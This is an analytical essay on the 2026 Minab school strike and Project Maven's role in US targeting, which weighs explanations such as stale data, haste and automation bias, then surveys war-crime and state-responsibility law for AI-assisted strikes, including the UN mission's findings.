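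In earlier wars, staff needed hours to prepare such lists and work out how each target served the operation's aims. People involved in the Pentagon's investigation said Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. That figure covers only the preparation of lists, so it doesn't show how long lawyers or commanders spent on their reviews.

Another check that might have caught the error is target vetting, in which officials look at new imagery and at any disagreement about what a target is. US doctrine makes it optional, though a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it on the opening day of a war would be "unthinkable". Centcom did vet targets before this one, but it is unclear whether it used the optional process, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

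The other check is a review by civilian-harm staff, who map where civilians live and work and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. The Pentagon built up these teams after a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians. The Trump administration ended the program in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because so few were left and partly because planners chose not to involve them. The officials who described this could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. Someone whose job was to look for civilians would probably at least have searched for schools.

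The shortage of time was also partly a choice. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* quotes Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon special counsel, who distinguishes targets that appear during combat from those planned in advance for an operation "launched by choice". If an analyst needs 30 minutes to compare a target's latest satellite image with an older one, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour day for about 63 analysts. That would be a lot of work for a depleted staff, but it is a very small share of the resources a war requires.

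Officials involved in the investigation said some Centcom personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why the personnel expected this.

### What is on the record

Most of this account comes from people who would not give their names.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Centcom's commander, on preliminary findings, and weapons analysts who identified Tomahawk fragments |
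| The site had visibly become a school years earlier | Commercial satellite images and the school's own website |
| An analyst recorded the changes in 2019 | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| Maven cut list-building from hours to minutes | Unnamed people involved in the investigation |
| No civilian-harm staff reviewed the site | Unnamed officials involved in the investigation |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag stale data | Unnamed officials involved in the investigation |
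| Nothing shows that Maven was at fault | A Palantir spokesperson |

The unnamed officials include some directly involved in the investigation, and their account fits the satellite images. But they chose what to disclose, and told Bloomberg they could share only some of what they knew.

US officials have said little publicly about the strike. Turse reports that a preliminary inquiry in March attributed it to an American "targeting error". On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, said that preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with US forces, according to Zee News. President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. More than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven identified the school as a target, but the Pentagon declined to answer publicly while the investigation continued.

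Cooper had appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to investigate. The general submitted the findings in April, and by September officials said the work was nearly complete. Meanwhile, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, a story carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had not released its report by late September, and apparently still had not by early December. UN investigators published their own findings in September and called the strike a war crime.

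### Competing explanations

Albergotti's sources blame the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Software can compare far more images and documents than analysts can, and an ordinary internet search would have found the school.

This is plausible for software set up to make the comparison. But Albergotti also writes that, in the usual procedure, human reviewers look over the targets in the last day or two before a strike and request a computer comparison of old and new images if they notice an anomaly. Reviewers with outdated pictures had little reason to notice an anomaly, and so little reason to request the comparison that might have corrected their mistake.

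The officials Bloomberg cites put more weight on overreliance, saying that some Centcom personnel depended too much on the AI in Maven. They did not say how many did, or whether any of them skipped a check as a result. NDTV's summary goes further and presents overreliance on AI as the cause the Pentagon itself recognizes. In the original story, it is one of several failures, alongside old intelligence, haste and staff cuts.

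Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for finding faults in it, and that there was no indication its software caused the error. The company has an obvious interest in saying this, but two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that personnel who use such tools often understand them differently from how the contract describes them. Officers do not normally read procurement contracts, so a user could easily think that a system combining more than 150 data inputs also checks them against each other.

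After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. It has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work, which supports Albergotti's view that software could have helped. The addition also suggests that Maven had no equivalent function on 28 February. If so, the staff were relying on a check that Maven did not perform.

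Accounts conflict on what Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven, did. Military Times reports that it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes, and The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role in which it scanned and summarized documents, while Baker, in his article on the strike, denied that language models had anything to do with the targeting. None of these accounts shows that Claude assessed the Minab site. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* likewise says that no AI system has been shown to have assessed the site, and it cites Cooper's statement that humans make the final decision on what to attack.

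The explanations are compatible, though they have been argued as alternatives. Bad data explains why the school was on the list, and overreliance would help explain why nobody removed it. Palantir's reply is consistent with both.

### Somalia before and after Maven

A single disaster can't show whether AI makes wrong strikes more or less common. In November 2026 the monitoring group Airwars and the news site The Intercept published a comparison of Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when the Pentagon introduced Maven's image-recognition models there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

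| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

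The evidence that each strike became more dangerous is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and slightly more than one in five of 153 is about 32. If the true risk per strike had stayed the same, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear by chance about one time in four.

American policy also changed in the same year. Before Maven arrived, Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened the rule that strikes there required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders could now approve strikes, as *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) also describes. The military also used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the risk to civilians without any AI.

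It is also unclear how much the military used Maven in the second period. Kraus reports that special operators in Somalia disconnected the software at first and came to use it only over time. The number of strikes it assisted is still classified, according to the Airwars version of Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026).

One of the best-documented strikes of the second period seems to have involved ordinary human error. On 1 April 2018 a drone strike on a pickup truck killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her four-year-old daughter. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes how members of an American task force watched live video of people getting in and out of the truck and mistook the woman and child for an adult man. The Pentagon's inquiry found that the task force members had followed standard procedures.

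The study therefore does not show that Maven caused the additional deaths, and The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed. The study supports the more modest conclusion that there is no evidence Maven's introduction reduced harm to civilians in Somalia. Maven's defenders had predicted that it would reduce such harm. After the Kabul strike of 2021, which did not involve Maven, a member of the Maven team claimed that the ten victims would have lived if the military had applied AI to its drone video sooner.

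Better evidence would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules, but the US military may be unable to make that comparison. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. This appears to be the first time it has admitted killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike. But when Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about the strike, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. If that is true, nobody can calculate how often AI-assisted strikes go wrong.

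### A correct detection in Barisha

The 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha shows how an AI detection can lead to a wrong strike even when the model makes no error. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, and most of the surveillance was on the compound. About 300 meters away, a farm worker named Barakat was going home from an olive press with two friends.

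Maven detected their vehicle, which the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends and tore off Barakat's right arm. Shabibi (2026) explains in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven's part became public only that year, through Katrina Manson's book about the program. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

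If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and an accuracy test would have counted the detection as a success. The mistake was to conclude that the people inside were a threat, and there is no public evidence that this conclusion came from the software.

Better detection can help or harm civilians, depending on what people do with the extra information. It can even increase the number of wrong strikes if the commander's judgment doesn't improve. Suppose observers without software notice 40 of 100 passing civilian vehicles, and a commander wrongly attacks one in 20 of those they notice, which makes two wrong strikes. If software raises the number they notice to 80 and the commander's judgment stays the same, there will be four wrong strikes.

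### Targets by the thousand

Maven's effect on the number of targets is easier to document than its effect on accuracy. With its help, the 18th Airborne Corps sometimes sent Ukraine 70 possible targets in a day, and the record was 267. In the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to a White House count in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That averages about 340 a day.

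Manson's book quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Rapid acceptance is not always careless, since a trained officer may need only a second to recognize a tank in a clear picture. But an officer who has accepted a hundred correct labels may check the next one just as quickly, even if it is wrong.

Slow approval has drawbacks too. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired Air Force general David Deptula recalls that planners in the 2015 campaign against the Islamic State sometimes needed more than 45 days to get a target approved. He blames a requirement for complete certainty that some strikes would cause no collateral damage. Palantir has demonstrated software meant to show whether civilians are in or next to a proposed target, which could in theory speed up such checks. The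 school in Minab would be a fair test of such software if testers gave it only the data available before the strike.

### Lavender and the 10 percent error rate

The best-known claim about rushed human approval of AI recommendations comes from an April 2024 report by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. It covered Lavender, the Israeli system that scored people in Gaza for suspected links to militant groups. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the outlets that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people early in the war and that the army knew it was wrong about 10 percent of the time. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

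The 10 percent figure reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred names. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had at most a loose link to a militant group. The figure does not measure how many of them Israel attacked or how many bystanders died with them. Checking that a target is male would remove very few of these errors, because a man wrongly marked as a fighter would pass.

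The Israeli military denied the report, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The Guardian soon found a 2023 video that makes the first claim hard to accept. In it, an Israeli intelligence officer said the military had used a machine-learning tool in 2021 to find more members of militant groups by their similarity to known ones. He also said that people, not the tool, made the decisions.

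In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May. Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 dead by the same month. The military disputed the figures. Even if correct, they are poor evidence about Lavender's accuracy, because they cover all kinds of attack and include bystanders killed in strikes on real fighters.

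Lavender would be a clearer example of model error than Minab, since the system reportedly marked the wrong people, but nobody outside the military has been able to test it. The officers also said commanders knew the error rate and still allowed a 20-second review. If their account is accurate, the army had decided to accept a flaw it knew about.

### Experiments on catching wrong advice

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Experiments support that concern, though none of those described here tested military reviewers.

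The study closest to targeting is *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues. Volunteers saw a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answers. The robot disagreed at random, but the volunteers changed their answers in most of those cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

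The volunteers were unsure of their memories and did not know that the robot was guessing, so deferring to it was not absurd. An officer looking at a clear image of a playground would be in a stronger position to judge the target, but one who sees only a classification from a database would be in much the same position as the volunteers.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes, with suggestions from a language model. All of the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others.

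The 12-point difference is an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three with errors, the doctors lost about 23 points on those, despite their training and more than 12 minutes per case. Still, they did not follow the bad advice every time. The trial was small and diagnosis differs from targeting, but the result is evidence against the idea that a course on the limits of AI is enough to make a reviewer reliable.

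In both experiments, people followed wrong advice. The reported problem at Minab was closer to the other kind of automation bias, in which people miss something because the machine did not warn them. That kind may be harder to correct through training, because reviewers have no particular recommendation to question.

### Where the error was

Even if Maven's models had been perfect at recognizing objects, the school at Minab would have stayed on the target list if nobody had run them on a current image of the site. If the 2019 remark had reached the official database, the school would probably have come off the list, whatever software the planners used. And even if the entry had stayed wrong, the planners would have had a good chance of catching the mistake if someone had checked a recent image of the site.

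The public evidence suggests that the error began in the data and went uncorrected because people relied on checks that did not exist or were not carried out. Nothing published so far shows a model error. Maven apparently made the problem worse by speeding up the preparation of target lists and by leading some staff to think it was checking the intelligence.

Minab is weak evidence that AI makes mistakes people can't recognize, because a human reviewer would recognize a soccer pitch and play markings. But it is strong evidence that human approval is not a sufficient safeguard, since the reviewers missed an error that would have been obvious from the right photograph.

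The unreleased report could change this assessment. If it showed that a Maven model had processed a recent image of the school and still labeled it a naval building, the strike would count as a model error, and investigators would have to ask why the people who approved the strike did not see the playground.

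## Who is responsible when no part broke and no one meant it

Whether anyone should be held responsible for the strike on the school in Minab depends on what the people involved knew and checked. The law of war had categories for such cases long before armies used trained models. It distinguishes deliberate attacks on civilians from honest mistakes and weapon malfunctions, and it treats the responsibility of individuals separately from that of states.

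### Misuse, mistake and malfunction in law

Not every violation of the law of war is a war crime. In *The Iranian School Strike* (2026), Gabor Rona, a law professor who helped draft the International Criminal Court's definitions of crimes, gives the example of a state that denies prisoners of war their musical instruments. This violates the Third Geneva Convention, but apparently no court could convict anyone for it.

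Similarly, the court's statute does not make it a war crime to breach the duty to take feasible precautions, which is the duty that matters most for targeting errors. The drafters left such breaches off their list of war crimes because they thought the standard was too vague to justify punishment.

To convict someone over a wrong strike, a prosecutor therefore usually must prove what that person was thinking. Heller explains that people are guilty if they intend a war crime or know that one is virtually certain to result. The court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. Customary international law, which binds states through general practice rather than by treaty, sometimes also accepts *recklessness*, or going ahead despite knowing that a crime could result. A soldier who destroys an ambulance because he honestly mistakes it for a tank is not guilty of a war crime, even if he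 was grossly careless. A soldier whose normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians is not guilty either, provided he did not suspect a fault.

A state is responsible if its armed forces breach one of its international obligations, in principle even without proof of intent. Magdalena Pacholska, a researcher at the Asser Institute, notes in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) that a mechanical malfunction usually excuses the state as *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control. A design flaw the state overlooked may not, because a 1977 treaty obliges its members to review new weapons.

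Applied to the missile that hits a bus, the rules work out roughly like this:

| What happened | The person who attacked | The state | The maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander knew it was a bus | Guilty of a war crime | Responsible | No criminal responsibility, unless its staff knowingly helped |
| The commander knew it might well be a bus and fired without checking | Guilty where recklessness is enough | Responsible | The same |
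| The crew honestly took it for a launcher | Not guilty, even if grossly careless | Responsible if they skipped feasible checks, but perhaps not if the mistake was reasonable | Its staff may be guilty if they knew of a flaw that misled the crew |
| A fin jammed | Not guilty, if they suspected no fault | Usually excused | Mainly a matter for contracts and national law |

Regulators, courts and customers constrain companies that sell to civilians, but Rona argues that few such controls apply to the military. Makers can also limit their role by contract. Palantir's position on Minab, for instance, is that it is not responsible for the data in Maven.

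### Where a model error fits

Suppose that in 2021 workers labeling training pictures mistakenly marked a few buses with roof racks as launchers. In 2023 testers tried the model on pictures that included no such buses, and officials approved it. In 2026 the model labels a bus as a launcher, and an officer relies on that label and orders a strike. The model worked as built, and the officer may have acted reasonably. The decisive mistake was a small labeling error made five years earlier by people who never saw the target.

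According to Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, the law professor Laurie Blank calls this problem "temporal accountability collapse". On this account, the classification error arises during training, years before the strike, and by the time someone dies, the death is hard to trace to the original human mistake.

Some earlier targeting errors also had causes that dated back years. The Chinese embassy in Belgrade moved three years before the bombing, and an engineer had asked for a climb indicator in Aegis more than eight years before the Vincennes fired. But investigators could find the old address and the missing indicator. A wrong label is harder to find when it is one of a million training examples. Engineers could test whether the mislabeled buses caused the error by retraining the model without them, but only if they already suspected those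 pictures.

"Collapse" is too strong if someone could still have checked the target. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* points out that the duty to verify applies to the entire targeting process, including the stages that use AI. An officer who could have looked at the bus cannot blame the labelers for the decision not to look. The word fits better when the weapon chooses the target or when the officer sees only a label.

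It is also unclear whether wrong intelligence from an AI system is a mistake of fact or a technical error, a question Pacholska raises. Lawyers traditionally do not treat harm from a technical error as a breach, so a state that put every model error in that category could dismiss them all as bad luck. "Mistake of fact" seems to fit better, because the model worked as designed and the officer acted on a false belief. It is also stricter for the state, which would have to show that relying on the model was reasonable.

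### Heller and Bo on accountability gaps

Critics say autonomous weapons create an *accountability gap*, in which a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person had intended it, but nobody involved had a guilty state of mind. Heller accepts that this will happen, but argues that soldiers' honest mistakes and ordinary malfunctions leave the same gap, so it counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger with them than with soldiers.

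Heller also thinks critics exaggerate the responsibility gap. They point to the "many hands" involved, from programmers to commanders, who can all blame one another. He replies that many hands can make a conviction easier, because only one person has to be guilty. Suppose a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it didn't know it could make this mistake, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime.

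Aiding usually means helping someone else commit a crime, and the officer in this example committed none. The programmer could also have known that the weapon confuses uniforms without knowing that someone would use it near policemen. Heller's argument would be stronger if the programmer had hidden the flaw from an officer who planned to use the weapon in a city.

Prosecuting someone higher up usually wouldn't help either. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but only if a subordinate committed one.

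Marta Bo, an international lawyer at the Asser Institute, replied to Heller in 2025. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, she objects first to comparing soldiers with machines, because armed forces mostly combine the two. People choose the training data and the patterns that count as suspicious, and the software then influences which targets people consider. When a rushed officer approves a wrong label, it makes little sense to ask whether the error was human or artificial. There are also no reliable statistics on human targeting errors to compare with a model's error rate.

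Her second objection is that accountability gaps are not inevitable, since they exist partly because the law mainly punishes intended harm and governments rarely want to pursue other cases. She draws on *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024), which describes how everyone involved in a strike can feel blameless. The analyst who estimated the casualties can blame the commander for wanting an unrealistically low number, while the commander blames bad intelligence. After the 2015 attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital, a general told the Senate that the strike was a mistake. Bo asks whether people use that word too readily for failures of the whole system.

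The first objection weakens both sides, because if nobody can compare the error rates, neither Heller nor the critics can show whether machines will leave more or fewer unpunished errors than soldiers. Heller's narrower point still holds, since the existence of a gap in responsibility does not by itself distinguish machines from soldiers.

Bo's second objection is stronger because it doesn't depend on a comparison. States could narrow the gap in responsibility for both soldiers and machines by punishing people who knowingly take unjustified risks or fail to supervise a system. Hathaway and Khan also propose legal responsibility for recklessness.

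But such a rule could punish the wrong person. Bo cites research on aviation, where people kept blaming pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. A reviewer with 29 seconds per target is easy to blame, though someone else decided how many targets to send her. In 2025 Bo wrote that no court had yet tried a war crime involving an AI targeting system, so it was unknown how judges would divide the blame.

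### What states answer for

Pacholska argues that AI raises no special problem for state responsibility, because legal responsibility depends on the commander's decision to use a weapon, and commanders act for the state however independently the weapon behaves afterwards.

In both versions of Pacholska's main example, villagers fleeing an attack at night approach a military base with machetes, which they carry for protection. The base's automated defense system identifies them as a threat, and they ignore its warnings. In the first version, the commander asks sentries to look, they confirm the threat, and he approves the attack. If he could not feasibly have done more, Pacholska thinks his mistake was honest and reasonable and the state probably broke no law. In the second version, the system fires without separate confirmation. The state is then responsible, because the commander used the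 system without doing everything practical to verify the target.

So a state can be responsible for a model error that nobody intended, but it may escape responsibility if its forces were careful enough. Pacholska supports this with rulings by a commission on the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia and by the British High Court, though she calls the support for it modest. In the first version, perhaps nobody broke the law, even though the villagers died. The same would be true if the sentries had raised the alarm without any AI.

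In one published hypothetical, a state keeps armed underwater drones at sea to fire missiles if it comes under attack. The drones have passed its military's standard tests. Two foreign warships then sail peacefully through the state's territorial waters, which international law permits as *innocent passage*. The drones mistake this for an imminent attack and sink both ships, which could start a war. The cause might be poor training data, weak tests or an oversensitive system, and the developers may never find out which.

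The state's responsibility then depends on how much care the law demands:

| Standard | Did the state break the law? |
|---|---|
| Strict liability, under which care is no defense | Yes |
| Good faith and reasonable care | Perhaps not, if it built and tested the drones as a reasonable state would |
| Extra caution, including attempts to hack the drones and trials against rival AI systems | Probably, because such tests should have revealed the error |

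States seem most likely to accept the middle standard. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, the United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for a mistake about whether it was under attack, and several other governments seemed to agree. But that crew had minutes to decide, whereas a state has years to test a drone, so the test of reasonableness should be stricter for the drone. The state would also struggle to plead *force majeure*, which is unavailable if its own conduct contributed to the event or if it had accepted the risk.

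In 2022 a group of government experts meeting in Geneva affirmed that states are responsible for any internationally wrongful act involving autonomous weapons. That does not settle which acts are wrongful. In November 2026 governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

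### When using a model outside its tested conditions becomes misuse

Suppose officials approved a classifier only for clear weather. An officer who knows this but relies on it in snow without looking at the pictures is misusing it. If the approval doesn't mention weather and the test pictures all happened to show clear skies, the officer may be blameless, and the fault lies with whoever planned the tests. Once the army has seen the classifier fail in snow, it can no longer claim that it didn't know. Heller makes the same point about operators who keep using a weapon after it has behaved unpredictably.

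The case is harder when an officer knows only that nobody has tested the classifier in snow. Pacholska quotes the view that attackers cannot meet their legal duties unless they can foresee that an autonomous weapon will engage only lawful targets. Taken literally, this would rule out most weapons, including artillery, since some shells will always miss.

Gunners can't tell which shell will miss, but they know roughly how far their shells scatter, and that is enough to keep the aim point away from a bus stop. An officer who uses an untested classifier doesn't know roughly how often it will be wrong, and so can't judge whether an attack is acceptable. That ignorance is a poor excuse, because the officer knew about it beforehand and could have had someone look at each target, or not used the classifier.

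Testing in snow would give the officer an error rate, but no agreed rule sets how low that rate must be. Bo asks whether an error rate of 50 or 70 percent would make an autonomous weapon unlawful in itself, and finds wide disagreement about how much error is tolerable.

Fielding a weapon with known unpatched flaws is similar, because people again accept a risk they could have reduced. Delay is easier to condemn when a fix exists, as it often does for an ordinary software flaw. An army may have no quick way to make a classifier work in snow, but it can immediately stop using the classifier there. A software flaw also usually causes a wrong strike only if an enemy exploits it, and that enemy then bears much of the blame, whereas the army has nobody else to blame when a classifier fails because of snow.

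Data poisoning combines the two problems. In another version of the underwater drone case, an enemy corrupts the drones' training data. If the enemy does this before the state runs its own tests, and reasonable security or testing would have prevented the strike, the state is probably responsible for the strike too. The state has a better defense if the enemy alters the drones after the tests and gets past reasonable security.

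### The UN finding on Minab and Lamerd

On 17 September 2026, a fact-finding mission created by the UN Human Rights Council reported on two strikes in Iran on 28 February, one on the school in Minab and one on a sports center in Lamerd. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in both. That standard is lower than the proof a criminal court needs, and the report is not binding.

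The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to DT Next's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That rules out a stray missile, but the mission did not conclude that the United States knew it was attacking a school. It classified the strike as an indiscriminate attack. American forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had not adequately verified it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission believed that the United States was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building, and it called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026).

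In March, before the mission reported, Rona had been more cautious. He thought the strike almost certainly violated the duty to take precautions, but doubted that it violated the ban on directing attacks at civilians if the attackers honestly believed the building was military. *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Bo, 2026) offers a way to connect the two positions. A failure to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Human Rights Watch (2026) also rejected the idea that the strike was a "blameless mistake".

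The mission's finding is weakest on who was aware of the risk. At least one American analyst reportedly noted the changes at the site in 2019, but the planners in 2026 may never have seen the note. It may be fair to say that the United States knew, even if no single official knew both that the building had changed and that it was a target. To convict an individual, a court would need evidence about that person. An official who knew that such records were often out of date and still chose to skip the checks might be reckless, but the International Criminal Court's usual standard of intent and knowledge would be much harder to meet. The mission had no American evidence about who knew, because the US government did not answer its requests in June for information and meetings, according to Voice of America's *Комісія ООН звинувачує США у можливих воєнних злочинах в Ірані*.

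The reasoning reported in the press does not depend on AI, because planners with a handwritten list would have had the same duty to check the building. Bo argued in March that if the planners had given an AI system outdated data, doing so would have violated the duty to take precautions, partly because such systems can flag old data. Later reports suggest that Maven may not have had this function at the time. This weakens that part of her argument, but the planners still had to check the data.

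In Lamerd, the mission found that missiles had scattered tungsten pellets over the sports center and a residential area. DT Next reports that 22 civilians died, while The Straits Times reports 22 killed or injured. The mission again found the attack indiscriminate. The main dispute here is over who fired, since US Central Command said in March that it had launched no strikes into the city that day.

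The White House dismissed the council's work as "unserious nonsense" and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither statement addressed the evidence about the school. President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose, which may be true but does not rebut a charge of recklessness.

Prosecutions seem unlikely for now. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, and Rona sees no prospect of an American criminal investigation under the present administration. He argues that failing to take adequate precautions is a crime under the US War Crimes Act, which incorporates part of a 1907 treaty that protects buildings used for religion, art, science or charity. The treaty doesn't mention schools, so his argument depends on a generous reading of it. If he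 is right, a later administration could still prosecute, because the law sets no time limit when victims have died. Rona thinks the officials who set the policies behind the strike would be at greater risk than the people who launched the missiles, who would be guilty only if they knew their orders were unlawful or if the orders were manifestly unlawful.
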